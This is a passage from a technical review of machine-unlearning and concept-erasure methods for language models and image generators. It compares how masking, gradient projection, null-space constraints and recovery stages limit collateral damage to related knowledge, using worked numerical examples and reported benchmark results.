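The facts seem to have been split evenly between the two places. If editing the adapter nearly always works better, the place where a fact is stored will be the better place to edit about half the time, which is close to the 47% found. The experiment shows that one part of a model can be much easier to edit than another, and that this can matter more than where a fact is stored. It doesn't rule out that location is useful when the candidate regions are equally easy to edit.

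Qian and colleagues propose choosing value vectors by the predicted effect of the actual update. For each vector, they estimate what a small unlearning step confined to it would do, and compute

(F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε).

F is the predicted forgetting, R the predicted damage to the retain set, P the predicted damage to other behaviour that needs protection, and N the effect on neutral text. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A vector with F = 8, R = 7, P = 0 and N = 2 scores about 0.5, while one with F = 5, R = 2, P = 0 and N = 1 scores about 3. The method ranks the second vector higher because changing it does much less damage, even though it also causes less forgetting.

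The best vectors depend on the loss. On TOFU, the selections for NPO and SimNPO shared only about a quarter of their vectors, although the models had to forget the same kind of data. A method that only locates the knowledge would select the same vectors for both losses.

The best vectors may also change during unlearning, so Qian and colleagues reconsider the selection late in the run and may replace up to 10% of it. On TOFU, this raised the final score (forgetting minus collateral damage) by only 0.002 with NPO and 0.005 with SimNPO. The procedure was unlikely to lower the score, because it compares completed runs on that same score and includes the run with the unchanged selection.

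Their comparison of selection methods is more useful because it includes random value vectors on both TOFU and LACUNA. All methods could change the same number of weights, and the score was again forgetting minus collateral damage.

| Rank among ten existing methods | TOFU, NPO | TOFU, SimNPO | LACUNA, NPO | LACUNA, SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3rd | 3rd | 9th | 10th |
| MemFlex | 8th | 9th | 2nd | 1st |
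| WAGLE | 10th | 10th | 3rd | 7th |

On TOFU, randomly selected vectors beat both MemFlex and WAGLE, which supports the finding of Lee and colleagues. Even the new method's initial selection beat random vectors by only 0.003 with NPO and 0.002 with SimNPO. On LACUNA, however, MemFlex and WAGLE both beat random selection. The losses and the unit of selection were the same on both benchmarks, so the reversal must come from something else, such as the data, the model or how the model learned the data.

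LACUNA scatters each group's weights at random, so nearly every value vector holds about the same share of the forget data. MemFlex and WAGLE therefore probably didn't gain their advantage by picking vectors that contain more of it. More likely, the vectors they picked were easier to use for forgetting without disturbing other outputs. Qian and colleagues also ran gradient difference on LACUNA, but they didn't include random vectors in that comparison, so the question about OracleGrad's restriction remains open.

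## Restricting the direction of the update

SalUn and the localization methods restrict which weights can change, but not whether each one rises or falls. Other methods let any weight change but restrict the update to directions that shouldn't harm performance on retained data. They find these directions using the gradient of the retain loss or the model's activations on retained inputs.

### Moving a weight only when both gradients agree

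A positive gradient means that raising a weight would raise the loss, so training lowers that weight. If a weight's forget and retain gradients have the same sign, the same change lowers both losses. If the signs differ, a change that lowers the forget loss raises the retain loss.

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, introduced Disruption Masking, which blocks the harmful movements. If f and r are a weight's forget and retain gradients, the method replaces f with

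f if f and r have the same sign, and 0 otherwise.

The table applies this rule to four weights with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Weight | Forget gradient | Retain gradient | Change without the mask | Change with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 4 | −2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 3 | +0.1 | 0 |

For a small step, a loss changes by roughly the sum of each weight's gradient times its change. Without the mask, the forget loss falls by 3.0 and the retain loss rises by 0.6. With the mask, the forget loss falls by only 1.3, but the retain loss also falls, by 0.5. SalUn's mask would select weights 1 and 3, which have the largest forget gradients, raising the retain loss by 0.5.

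The retain gradient from a single batch is noisy, so Sondej and colleagues use the signs of its running average. These match the signs of the unlearning gradient for about half of the weights, and a mask blocks updates to the rest. The method recomputes the mask at every step, so a weight blocked at one step may still change later.

They were mainly interested in whether forgetting lasts. They made models of 14 million to 1 billion parameters forget Python programming or hazardous biology, then trained the models on the removed material again. Their full method, MUDMAN, also computes the forget gradient on a copy of the model that has relearned the material, and keeps its size constant. They report a 40% improvement over TAR, the earlier method that trains for resistance to relearning, and most of the improvement came from the mask. They searched for the best settings for each version separately,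 so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the difference.

These experiments don't show whether the mask protects neighbouring concepts. For Python, the researchers measured retention by the loss on Wikipedia text. For biology, they rejected any run that lowered MMLU accuracy by more than one point. But they had first removed all biology and health questions from MMLU, so a model could have lost much of its ordinary knowledge of biology and still passed.

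The mask may also be more useful for saving time than for preventing damage. In the discussion of *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on the same work, a reader questioned a demonstration in which the retain loss rose sharply without the mask. One of the researchers replied that slower forgetting would have let training on retained data keep up better, though not perfectly, but the run would have taken much longer.

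In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) compared the update that would make a model forget that the capital of France is Paris with the updates for other facts. From the similarity of the updates, they estimate that the model would forget Spain's capital 84% as strongly as France's, and less closely related facts about 8% as strongly.

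When the update was masked using Italy's capital as the retained fact, it still did some harm to the fact about Spain, because the facts about Italy and Spain don't depend on each weight in exactly the same way. The harm was 33% as large as the intended effect on a reworded version of the Paris fact. Blocking whole rows and columns of the weight matrix reduced this to 5%. The update to each weight is an incoming activation multiplied by an outgoing gradient, so the harm tends to run along rows and columns. This is one example with a few facts, but it suggests that a mask on individual weights can miss damage even to a very close neighbour of the retained example.

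### Removing the conflicting part of the step

Two gradients conflict if their inner product is negative, because a step that lowers one loss then raises the other. Gradient projection subtracts the part of the forgetting step that causes the conflict. If f and r now stand for the gradients over all weights, the corrected gradient is

d = f − (f·r / ‖r‖²) · r,

whenever f·r is negative. Otherwise d is simply f. In the example with four weights, f·r is −6 and ‖r‖² is 15, so d = f + 0.4r = (3.4, −2.4, 3.2, 0.2). The next table compares the three kinds of step. It includes a neighbour outside the retain set with gradient (1, −1, −4, 3), which has the same signs as the retain gradient but depends more on weight 3.

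| Step | Forget loss | Retain loss | Neighbour's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | −3.00 | +0.60 | +1.40 |
| Disruption Masking | −1.30 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Projection | −2.76 | 0 | +0.64 |

Projection keeps 92% of the forgetting without raising the retain loss, but the neighbour's loss still rises. Masking protects every example whose gradient has the same signs as the retain gradient, whatever the sizes of the components. This may explain why projection helped less than masking in the tests reported in *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*. But masking can still raise a neighbour's loss if even one sign in its gradient differs. For example, if the neighbour's gradient matched the retain gradient except for a −2 on weight 1, its loss would rise by 0.4.

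Projection also stops all forgetting when the two gradients point in opposite directions, because nothing remains after the subtraction. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery*, therefore allow a small amount of harm, ε. Their step is d = f + λr, with

λ = (−f·r − ε) / ‖r‖²,

or zero if this is negative. Setting ε to 0 gives ordinary projection. With ε = 3, the example has λ = 0.2, and the retain loss rises by 0.3, half as much as without any correction. The permitted harm adds up over the run, so the sum of ε times the learning rate roughly limits the total rise in the retain loss.

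Computing both gradients separately roughly doubles the work. The implicit version avoids this by adjusting λ after each step, which in effect makes it gradient difference with an adaptive retain weight. It increases λ if the retain loss has just risen by more than the allowed amount and decreases it otherwise.

To test the idea, Zhou and colleagues removed one class from a CIFAR-10 classifier by random labelling and varied only how they combined the two losses. All figures are percentages.

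| Combination | Removed class not recognised | Retained images correct | Test images correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.7 |
| Fixed weight | 98.4 | 96.9 | 91.0 |
| Projection of both gradients | 98.7 | 98.6 | 92.7 |
| Projection of the forget gradient only | 99.5 | 99.3 | 93.7 |
| Implicit version | 99.6 | 99.7 | 94.3 |

Restricting the direction improved both forgetting and retention in this test. But the fixed-weight version may have been poorly tuned, because Fan and colleagues reported 99.9% accuracy on retained images for both random labelling and SalUn in a similar experiment. The test also doesn't show whether the classes most similar to the removed one gained as much as the others.

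Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of unlearning on related concepts in an image generator. After their method removed Snoopy, a classifier based on CLIP recognised SpongeBob in 98.9% of images, compared with 98.5% for the original model. Under ESD, another unlearning method, recognition of SpongeBob fell to 82%, and recognition of Mickey Mouse fell from 98% to 65%. When Zhou and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, the score for how well pictures matched Rembrandt prompts barely changed, from 71.7 to 71.0.

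However, SPM, another baseline, also left SpongeBob recognisable in 98.1% of images and Mickey Mouse in 97.5%, so there was little damage left to prevent. The gain over SPM was clearer in forgetting, where the match with Van Gogh prompts fell to 45.0, compared with 51.7 for SPM. These comparisons are between whole methods, so they don't isolate the effect of restricting the direction.

### Avoiding conflict by looking ahead

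Patel and Qiu, in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, try to lead the model to weights where the gradients conflict less, without projecting anything. They take a trial step that lowers the retain loss, and measure the forget loss at the resulting weights. They then update the original weights to minimise

retain loss(θ) + forget loss(θ − αr),

where θ is the current weights and α is the size of the trial step. For small α, this is approximately

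retain loss(θ) + forget loss(θ) − α(f·r).

Minimising the last term increases the inner product between the gradients, so it favours gradients that align. Patel and Qiu monitored one layer during unlearning on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and its gradients stayed better aligned than with the ordinary sum of losses.

The effect on retention was mixed. When 10% of CIFAR-10 was deleted, the method's average gap to the retrained model was 0.9 points, compared with 2.2 for SalUn, although SalUn was slightly more accurate on retained images. When half of CIFAR-100 was deleted, the method again had the smaller average gap, 8.1 points against 8.5, but it classified only 87.2% of retained images correctly, compared with 98.9% for SalUn. Its average gap was still smaller because it matched the retrained model's accuracy on the deleted images almost exactly.

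For image generation, Patel and Qiu report the overall image quality of the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10, their method had a better FID score than SalUn (9.8 against 11.3). They don't report results for specific related concepts, so the evidence covers only general ability.

### Bargaining between forgetting and retention

A simple sum of gradients has another problem, which Wu and Harandi, in *MUNBa*, call gradient dominance. If one gradient is much longer than the other, it largely determines the direction of the step. They treat forgetting and retention as two players who must agree on a step d, and define each player's gain as the inner product of d with its own gradient. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard result in game theory, is the step of limited length that maximises

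log(f·d) + log(r·d).

The logarithms heavily penalize a tiny gain for either player, so the solution can't sacrifice one loss to improve the other. With two gradients, the solution scales them to equal length and adds them. In the earlier example, a step in this direction, as long as the unrestricted one, lowers the forget loss by 1.80 and the retain loss by 1.27.

A step that lowers both the forget loss and the retain loss exists unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions, in which case MUNBa adds noise to one gradient. Wu and Harandi also prove that neither loss rises if the learning rate is small enough. As with projection, this guarantee covers only the losses that the method uses, so it does not extend to concepts missing from the retain set.

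Their closest test of damage to related concepts used CLIP and photographs of 37 pet breeds. Removing one breed lowered accuracy on that breed from 52% to 2.5%, while accuracy on test images rose from 79% to 95%. The other breeds were in the retain set, so the edit also trained the model to classify them, which would hide any damage from forgetting. Accuracy on ImageNet, a broad collection of photographs, fell only from 60.1% to 59.4%.

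An earlier method, Scissor Hands, resets some weights and then applies gradient projection. In the same test it kept 91% accuracy on pet test images, but its ImageNet accuracy fell to 38%. Wu and Harandi suspect that the resetting stage caused the drop. Accuracy on the retained pets was a poor guide to the model's other abilities.

MUNBa did worse in the broader I-CARE tests of image generators, where it caused the most damage of the three methods. Wu and Harandi themselves note that most unlearning methods still visibly affect the remaining concepts.

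Comparisons with baselines also need care. Patel and Qiu, and Wu and Harandi, each removed 10% of the identities from a face-recognition model and reported an average gap of 0.1 points for their own method. But one paper reports a gap of 2.9 points for SalUn, and the other reports 0.6. Tuning probably accounts for part of the advantage that new methods show over baselines in such comparisons.

### Protecting the directions that retained inputs use

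The retain gradient combines the whole retain set into one direction, whereas null-space projection uses the inputs to each layer to protect many directions.

1. Run a sample of retained inputs through the model and record the activation vectors that enter a layer.
2. Find the directions that these vectors use, by calculating the eigenvectors of XXᵀ, where the columns of X are the recorded vectors. Directions with eigenvalues near zero are practically unused.
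3. Build a matrix P that keeps only the unused part of any vector, and replace the weight update Δ with ΔP.

For a retained vector x in the sample, Px is zero, so (W + ΔP)x = Wx and the layer's output doesn't change, however large Δ is. In the linear account of spread, this removes the overlap that causes damage to retained examples.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) uses this idea to replace facts in language models, a task closely related to unlearning. It searches for an update of the form ΔP that makes the model give the new answers, while penalizing large updates and changes to facts it edited earlier.

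A layer with two inputs and one output shows the limits of the guarantee. Both weights start at 5, and the goal is to lower the output for the forgotten input from 7 to 3. The retain sample contains only the input (1, 0), so projection allows only the second weight to change. The unrestricted update is the smallest one that reaches the goal.

| Input | Features | Original output | Unrestricted update | Null-space projection |
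|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained, in the sample | (1, 0) | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |
| Forgotten | (0.6, 0.8) | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Neighbour missing from the sample | (0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 | 0 |

Projection fully protects the retained input, but it damages the missing neighbour more than an update without projection would, because the second weight must now produce the whole change and the neighbour depends only on that weight.

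If the neighbour is added to the sample, the two retained inputs span both directions, so P becomes zero and the layer can't change at all. Forgetting is also impossible with the original sample if the input to be forgotten lies along (1, 0), the sample's direction. If that input lies very close to this direction, for example at (0.995, 0.1), forgetting is possible, but lowering its output by the same 4 points requires lowering the second weight by 40, which would reduce the neighbour's output from 5 to −35.

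### Evidence on null-space projection

AlphaEdit's protection is far from complete. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, used the method to make 2,000 edits to each of three language models. The CounterFact benchmark tests neighbouring facts by asking for the same kind of fact about closely related subjects. After the edits, scores on these questions fell from 89.5 to 69.0 for Llama-3-8B, from 78.1 to 66.1 for GPT2-XL and from 83.4 to 75.7 for GPT-J. These results closely match the original paper's. On another benchmark, ZsRE, scores on questions outside the scope of the edits didn't fall.

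Comparing each model before and after editing shows that the mathematical guarantee doesn't extend to many related facts, but not how much worse an edit without projection would have been. Performance was stable up to about 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. AlphaEdit also did poorly on LACUNA, where it left much of the target data in place.

Sondej and Yang choose the protected directions without a retain sample. They assume that directions common to many forget texts represent general knowledge, such as basic biology, and that the hazardous facts lie in the rarer ones. Before computing each update, their method, CIR, removes the average activation and 24 common directions from the activations, and does the same for the gradients with 36 directions. CIR doesn't require listing every neighbour in advance, but it could protect the target itself if the target is common in the forget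 texts. Sondej and Yang expect this problem with general tendencies such as deceptiveness.

They also argue that collateral damage makes forgetting easier to reverse, because further training on related text repairs the shared knowledge and restores the hazardous facts too. In 50 unlearning runs, later training could undo the forgetting that occurred after the retain loss had risen by 0.1%, but not the forgetting before that point. They therefore stopped CIR once its loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Its forgetting of hazardous biology and computer security lasted much better than that of two earlier methods, even though they allowed those methods a 3% rise. But they report no accuracy on ordinary biology or computing questions in the main experiments, so the evidence of low damage again concerns general text.

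Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested neighbouring subjects in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*. Their method, NSRU, adds a small trainable update to the attention layers and projects the update's input away from the directions that retained examples occupy. It trains the model to give a chosen safe answer, makes the original answer less likely, and also trains on retained data. The table shows Zephyr's accuracy in percent. "Adjacent" covers harmless MMLU subjects close to the removed topic, such as college biology and genetics.

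| Removed topic | Hazardous questions | Adjacent subjects | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 63.6 → 27.3 | 64.9 → 63.9 | 57.7 → 56.5 |
| Computer security | 44.7 → 27.7 | 55.3 → 52.3 | 57.7 → 57.5 |

Losses of one and three points on adjacent subjects are small for such thorough forgetting. The other methods in the comparison did far worse, but some of them seem to have been badly tuned. For example, the model's MMLU score fell to 23% with RMU, although it had fallen by only one point when Li and colleagues used RMU on the same model.

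Ju and colleagues tested the projection's contribution only on TOFU, with 5% of the invented authors removed. "Overlap" measures how closely the model's answers about retained authors match the correct ones.

| Version | Overlap, retained authors | TOFU utility |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.980 | 0.626 |
| Full method | 0.963 | 0.686 |
| Without projection | 0.902 | 0.612 |
| Without training on retained data | 0.297 | 0.000 |

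Projection reduced the loss on retained authors from 0.078 to 0.017. But without training on retained data, the model lost most of its knowledge of those authors even with projection. The projection protects at most 128 directions per layer, and on TOFU it estimates them from a single position, the end of each question. The activations that produce the rest of the answer may use other directions, which the update can still change.

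## Keeping the change small and protecting neighbours

Developers can also limit the size of an edit, which they can measure in the model's outputs, activations or weights.

### Limiting changes to the final image

Most erasure methods for image generators train on the model's noise prediction at individual steps. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* compares only finished images. Let G(z, c) be the image that the original model produces from starting noise z and prompt c, and G′(z, c) the edited model's image. Averaged over noise and prompts, training minimises

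‖G′(z, removed) − G(z, empty)‖² + β · ‖G′(z, neutral) − G(z, neutral)‖².

The first term makes the prompt "Superman" produce the image the original model would have generated from the same noise with an empty prompt. The second keeps the images for neutral prompts the same.

The gradient has to pass back from the finished image through every generation step. Storing all the intermediate values would take too much memory, so the researchers keep only the result of each step and recompute the rest.

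They also train a mask that switches off whole neurons instead of adjusting weights. The mask first has values between 0 and 1, which are then rounded to 0 or 1. They aim to change the outputs only slightly, even though each neuron is either kept or switched off entirely.

The researchers tested the method on FLUX.1-schnell, a generator with 12 billion parameters. They removed dangerous objects such as guns, fictional characters such as Superman and Batman, and art styles. "Detected" is how often a vision-language model still found the removed concept. The FID scores cover 5,000 general prompts, and lower is better.

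| Method | Objects detected | FID | Characters detected | FID | Styles detected | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 100% | 40.4 | 100% | 40.4 | 37% | 40.4 |
| ESD | 78% | 56.3 | 81% | 46.9 | 4% | 42.3 |
| Concept Ablation | 90% | 71.8 | 11% | 96.5 | 8% | 49.1 |
| EAP | 81% | 42.7 | 80% | 42.1 | 20% | 43.2 |
| Minimalist erasure | 43% | 43.6 | 10% | 44.4 | 1% | 41.5 |

The results for characters are the most informative, because Concept Ablation and minimalist erasure removed them about equally well. Concept Ablation more than doubled the FID, while minimalist erasure raised it by only four points. EAP had a slightly better FID for objects and characters, but it failed to remove most of them.

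The researchers had to adapt the other methods to FLUX, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The table also compares whole methods, so it doesn't separate the benefit of judging finished images from that of the mask. And a score on general prompts can't show whether removing Superman makes the model worse at generating Batman.

In a further test that bears on what "minimal" should mean, allowing changes in more of the network improved forgetting and reduced the damage. When the researchers tried to remove nudity by masking only the feed-forward layers, it remained in 58% of images and the FID rose to 65.3. Masking only the normalization layers, which rescale activations, left nudity in 28% of images, with an FID of 49.5. When they could mask both kinds of layer, the figures were 4% and 41.3.

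### Undoing changes that forgetting did not need

In *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) ask whether a language model that has forgotten its target can regain some of the other things it lost. They call a change "recoverable drift" if further training can reverse it without restoring the forgotten knowledge.

To look for such drift, they saved models at several stages of different unlearning methods and repaired a copy of each. They then measured how far activations on non-target text had moved from the original model's, in directions that matter for retained material. Repair generally reduced this distance and left forgetting nearly unchanged. The gain in retained ability varied between methods.

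Their own method, PTP-U, makes repair part of unlearning. For each fact u, they calculate a support score S. This is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after a question about the fact, minus the same average after a matched question that doesn't involve it. The method then tries to

minimise the average of KL(original model ‖ edited model) on non-target text, subject to S ≤ b for every fact.

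KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, here distributions over the next token. The threshold b is the fact's original score minus log 2. For example, if the question originally made the answer's tokens eight times as likely, on geometric average, as the matched question did, the edit must reduce that ratio to four or less.

The method has two stages:

1. **Editing.** It calculates small changes to the attention and feed-forward layers within a window of three layers. An estimate of curvature helps it choose changes that lower S with little effect on other outputs. It repeats this until every fact meets its threshold.
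2. **Recovery.** On non-target text, it trains the model towards a mixture of the current and original models' probabilities, at first in equal parts. If the original model gives a word 60% and the current one 20%, the target is 40%. It accepts an update only if every threshold still holds and the outputs have moved closer to the original model's. Otherwise it reverses the update and tries a smaller one.

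The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. "Hazardous" averages the biology and computer-security questions from WMDP.

| Version | Hazardous | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.0 | 68.4 |
| Editing only | 29.2 | 57.9 |
| Editing and recovery | 29.0 | 63.8 |
| Recovery without the thresholds | 44.6 | 64.8 |
| No editing stage | 34.3 | 60.3 |

Editing lowered the MMLU score by 10.5 points, and recovery restored 5.9 of them without reducing measured forgetting, so more than half of the damage was unnecessary. This result depended on the thresholds. Without them, recovery gained only one more point on MMLU, while accuracy on hazardous questions rose by nearly 16 points.

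This suggests that some of the damage reported for other methods is also avoidable, and that a model's score at the end of unlearning can overstate how much damage forgetting has to cause. Avoidable damage doesn't mean that the weights moved too far, because repairing it can move them even farther from the original. In the horse-and-donkey model, gradient ascent leaves the donkey at 6.5. The smallest further change that returns the donkey to 9 and keeps the horse at 4 gives weights of about s = 4.33, h = −0.33 and d = 4.67. This repair removes the output drift but leaves the weights 4.08 from the original, compared with 3.54 before it.

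Chen and colleagues also tested related knowledge on TOFU. After their method made the model forget 10% of the invented authors, the model answered 74% of questions about real authors correctly, compared with 59% under RMU and 71% under the best of the other methods that change weights. This is a fairly easy test, because real authors are probably less entangled with the forgotten ones than the remaining invented authors are. It also compares whole methods, so it doesn't show how much recovery contributed.

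Some of the forgotten knowledge may still be in the model. After 32 steps of fine-tuning on harmless data, the forgetting score was 70% for the full method and 48% for the version that used no thresholds during recovery. The thresholds made forgetting more durable, but they cover only the facts and types of question the researchers included.

### More training on the closest neighbours

PTP-U's recovery stage gives no extra weight to text close to the forgotten facts. Adaptive neighbourhood sampling, part of a method in *What Should LLMs Forget*, trains more often on the retained examples nearest to the forget set. Local Teacher Distillation also uses nearby examples, but to train a separate teacher.

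The researchers first measured how damage to retained examples relates to their closeness to the forget set. They represented each example by its activations before the main unlearning stage and calculated its distance from the average of the forget set, giving less weight to directions in which the forget examples vary a lot. They measured damage as the fall in word overlap between the model's answers before and after unlearning. Retained examples closer to the forget set lost more overlap.

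They then rank the retained examples from nearest to farthest and give each a sampling weight of

1 + β · max(0, 1 − rank/K),

where K is the number of examples that count as neighbours. With β = 2 and K = 200, the nearest example gets a weight of about 3, the 100th gets 2, and every example from the 200th onwards gets 1. The ranking stays almost the same throughout training, with a correlation of 0.998, so the method needs to calculate it only once.

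The researchers tested the effect on RWKU, a benchmark for removing knowledge of real people such as Stephen King, which includes separate questions about neighbouring knowledge. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, rewarding the model for refusing questions about the target and penalising words that reveal the facts. The scores measure overlap with the correct answers. "Target" is the average of three tests. One of these, also shown separately as "attacks", uses prompts designed to extract the forgotten facts.

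| Training | Sampling | Target | Attacks | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 76.9 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
| PPO | Uniform | 24.0 | 26.8 | 61.6 |
| PPO | Weighted | 23.7 | 32.5 | 67.7 |
| GRPO | Uniform | 22.1 | 31.5 | 65.3 |
| GRPO | Weighted | 22.6 | 34.0 | 71.1 |

Weighted sampling recovered about a quarter of the loss on neighbours. Only the sampling changed, so the comparison is fairly clean. However, attacks extracted more of the forgotten facts with both algorithms, by 5.7 points under PPO. Average forgetting stayed about the same because direct questions extracted fewer.

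Under GRPO, the gain from weighted sampling mostly repairs damage from another part of the same method. Adding a term that makes the model less certain about the forgotten facts lowered the neighbour score from 70.4 to 65.3, and weighted sampling then raised it to 71.1. The model still scored more than 16 points below the original on neighbouring knowledge.

### Weight drift over successive erasures

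Deletion requests often arrive one at a time. A developer can either keep editing the latest model or return to the original each time and remove everything requested so far. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* compares these approaches on a version of Stable Diffusion trained to draw 60 styles and 20 kinds of object. The researchers removed 12 styles or 12 objects with Concept Ablation, which redirects each one to a substitute, then tested the model on 12 other styles and 8 other objects.

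The first removal did little harm. After a few more, the repeatedly edited model had lost many of the concepts it was meant to keep, and after 12 removals it no longer produced meaningful pictures. Restarting from the original model for each request preserved far more, but it meant repeating all the earlier removals each time.

Weight drift followed the same pattern. After one request, both approaches had moved the weights about equally far. As more concepts were removed, the distance grew under repeated editing but stayed nearly constant with restarting.

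The study does not establish the cause, but repeated use of one substitute could make drift build up quickly. It found that removing different concepts with the same substitute changed the weights in very similar ways. Twelve changes of length 1 add up to a distance of 12 if they all point the same way, but to only about 3.5 if they are at right angles to one another.

The researchers added four kinds of restriction to the repeated edits:

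- **A penalty on distance.** The loss includes the size of the change from the previous model. Since the reference is not the original model, small changes can still accumulate.
- **Selective fine-tuning.** Only the weights with the largest product of weight and forgetting gradient, ignoring sign, can change.
- **Merging.** The developer removes each concept separately from the original model, discards the smaller weight changes and averages the rest.
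- **Gradient projection.** A language model lists concepts related to the target. The method then removes the part of the update that would alter how the cross-attention layers respond to their text vectors. This is close to null-space projection, with related prompts as the protected inputs.

The first three reduced drift and improved retention, with merging the most effective. Under all of them, however, the model kept concepts of a different kind from the removed ones better than concepts of the same kind. After losing 12 styles, for example, it was better at drawing the retained objects than the retained styles.

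Gradient projection was best at preserving concepts of the same kind as the forgotten one, for both styles and objects. When the model had to forget objects, though, projection preserved styles slightly less well than selective fine-tuning and merging did. Combining projection with another restriction improved results further.

Projection wasn't always better. When the researchers used ESD to remove celebrities from SDXL, a larger generator, merging preserved the other celebrities better than projection did, and combining the two methods worked better still.

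### Keeping activations within their natural range

A small edit can also push activations into a state that ordinary inputs never produce. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) test whether avoiding such states spares other concepts. They edit activation vectors directly, without changing the model's weights. For example, they remove information about a person's gender from the activations for a biography and check whether a classifier can still identify the person's profession.

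MANCE is based on the hypothesis that natural activations lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. It is designed to keep each edit close to this surface.

1. Train a classifier to detect the unwanted concept, and find the direction in which a small change to an activation would most affect its prediction.
2. Find the nearest activations from unedited inputs, and calculate the main directions in which they vary.
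3. Keep only the part of the erasing direction that lies along those directions, with more weight on those that vary most.
4. Move the activation by at most 10% of its average distance to these neighbours.
5. Repeat for 60 rounds, retraining the classifier every eight.

They tested 13 language models and three target concepts, 39 cases in total. Each case had a related control concept to preserve, such as profession when the target was gender. They set a limit on how much accuracy on the control could fall, then chose the point in each run that removed the most of the target within that limit.

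The table compares their strongest version, which first removes some simple statistical traces of the concept, with a version that lacks the manifold restriction. "Remaining" is how far a new classifier's accuracy on the removed concept exceeds the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. It is averaged over the cases that stayed within the limit.

| Allowed loss on the control | Cases within limit, restricted | Remaining | Cases within limit, unrestricted | Remaining |
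|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 33 of 39 | 1.6 | 20 of 39 | 5.7 |
| 3 points | 37 of 39 | 0.0 | 30 of 39 | 9.8 |
| 10 points | 39 of 39 | 0.0 | 33 of 39 | 9.8 |

The restricted edits removed more of the target and stayed within the limit more often. But the unrestricted version also lacked the 10% cap on each movement. It used one step size for every activation, the average from the restricted runs, so some activations may have moved much farther. The experiment therefore supports combining a natural direction with a local limit on size, but it doesn't show how much each contributes.

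Closely related concepts were still harder to protect. Avitan and colleagues removed each of 40 facial attributes, such as "male", from CLIP's image vectors. With a limit of one point, the method could preserve the five least correlated attributes for 39 of the 40 targets, but the five most correlated for only 19. With a limit of three points, these figures rose to 40 and 34. These tests measure what a classifier can detect in the activations, and the effect on a model's answers or pictures could differ.

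### Weight distance as a predictor of harm

*Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* gives a mathematical reason to expect that staying close to the original weights protects retained concepts. If g is the gradient of the retain loss at the original weights, H its curvature and D the distance moved, then the retain loss changes by at most about

‖g‖ · D + ½ · ‖H‖ · D².

This is an upper limit on the damage, and an edit can do far less. If the retain loss in the horse-and-donkey model is the squared change in the donkey's score, the gradient is zero at the original weights, ‖H‖ is 4, and the limit is 2D². The table applies this limit to the edits compared earlier and to the repaired model.

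| Edit | Distance moved | Limit on retain loss | Actual retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 3.54 | 25 | 6.25 |
| Gradient ascent, then recovery | 4.08 | 33 | 0 |
| Horse weight only | 5.00 | 50 | 0 |
| Shared weight only | 5.00 | 50 | 25 |
| All three weights | 5.74 | 66 | 0 |

A limit like this guarantees safety only when the distance is small enough, or the curvature low enough, to make the limit itself negligible.

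The researchers estimated the curvature by moving the image generator's weights in random directions and measuring how much the gradient changed. This estimate was very small near the original weights and rose with distance. However, ‖H‖ depends on the direction with the most curvature, which a random direction in a large network will almost certainly miss. An unlearning update is aimed at the target concept, and the text vectors of related concepts overlap with the target's, so the update may well move the weights in a direction that affects those concepts too.

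Their experiments do show that very large drift is a warning sign, since it accompanied the collapse under repeated editing, and restrictions that reduced it also improved retention. But the amount of drift may not fully explain these results, because selective fine-tuning and merging also change which weights move and how successive edits combine.

The distance an edit moves the model is a single number for the whole edit, so it can't predict which concepts will suffer. After researchers removed the style "Abstractionism", the model's accuracy on other styles varied widely, and it was lower for styles whose text vectors were more similar to that of the removed style. To predict harm to a particular neighbour, a developer would also need to know how much that neighbour depends on the direction of the change.

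## How much damage overlap makes unavoidable

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (September 2026), Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues relate collateral damage to the overlap between concepts inside an image generator. They derive the minimum amount that any method must change other concepts if it reliably erases its target, then compare thirteen methods.

### Overlap, robust erasure and preservation

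The definitions use the output of one cross-attention layer in the middle of Stable Diffusion, taken halfway through generation. For each prompt p, the researchers average this output over the image to get one activation vector, Φ(p). The edited model's vector for the same prompt is Φ′(p).

- **Activation region.** A concept's region is the set of vectors from all prompts whose images show that concept.
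- **Overlap coefficient.** Extend every region by a margin ρ in all directions. The coefficient κ is the share of the target's extended region, by volume, that also lies in the extended region of some other concept. It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1.
- **Robust erasure.** The residual rate is ε if, for every possible prompt, the edited model draws the target with probability at most ε. This includes prompts that don't name the target.
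- **Preservation error.** The error γ is the average distance between Φ′(p) and Φ(p) over prompts for all other concepts, with each concept counting equally.

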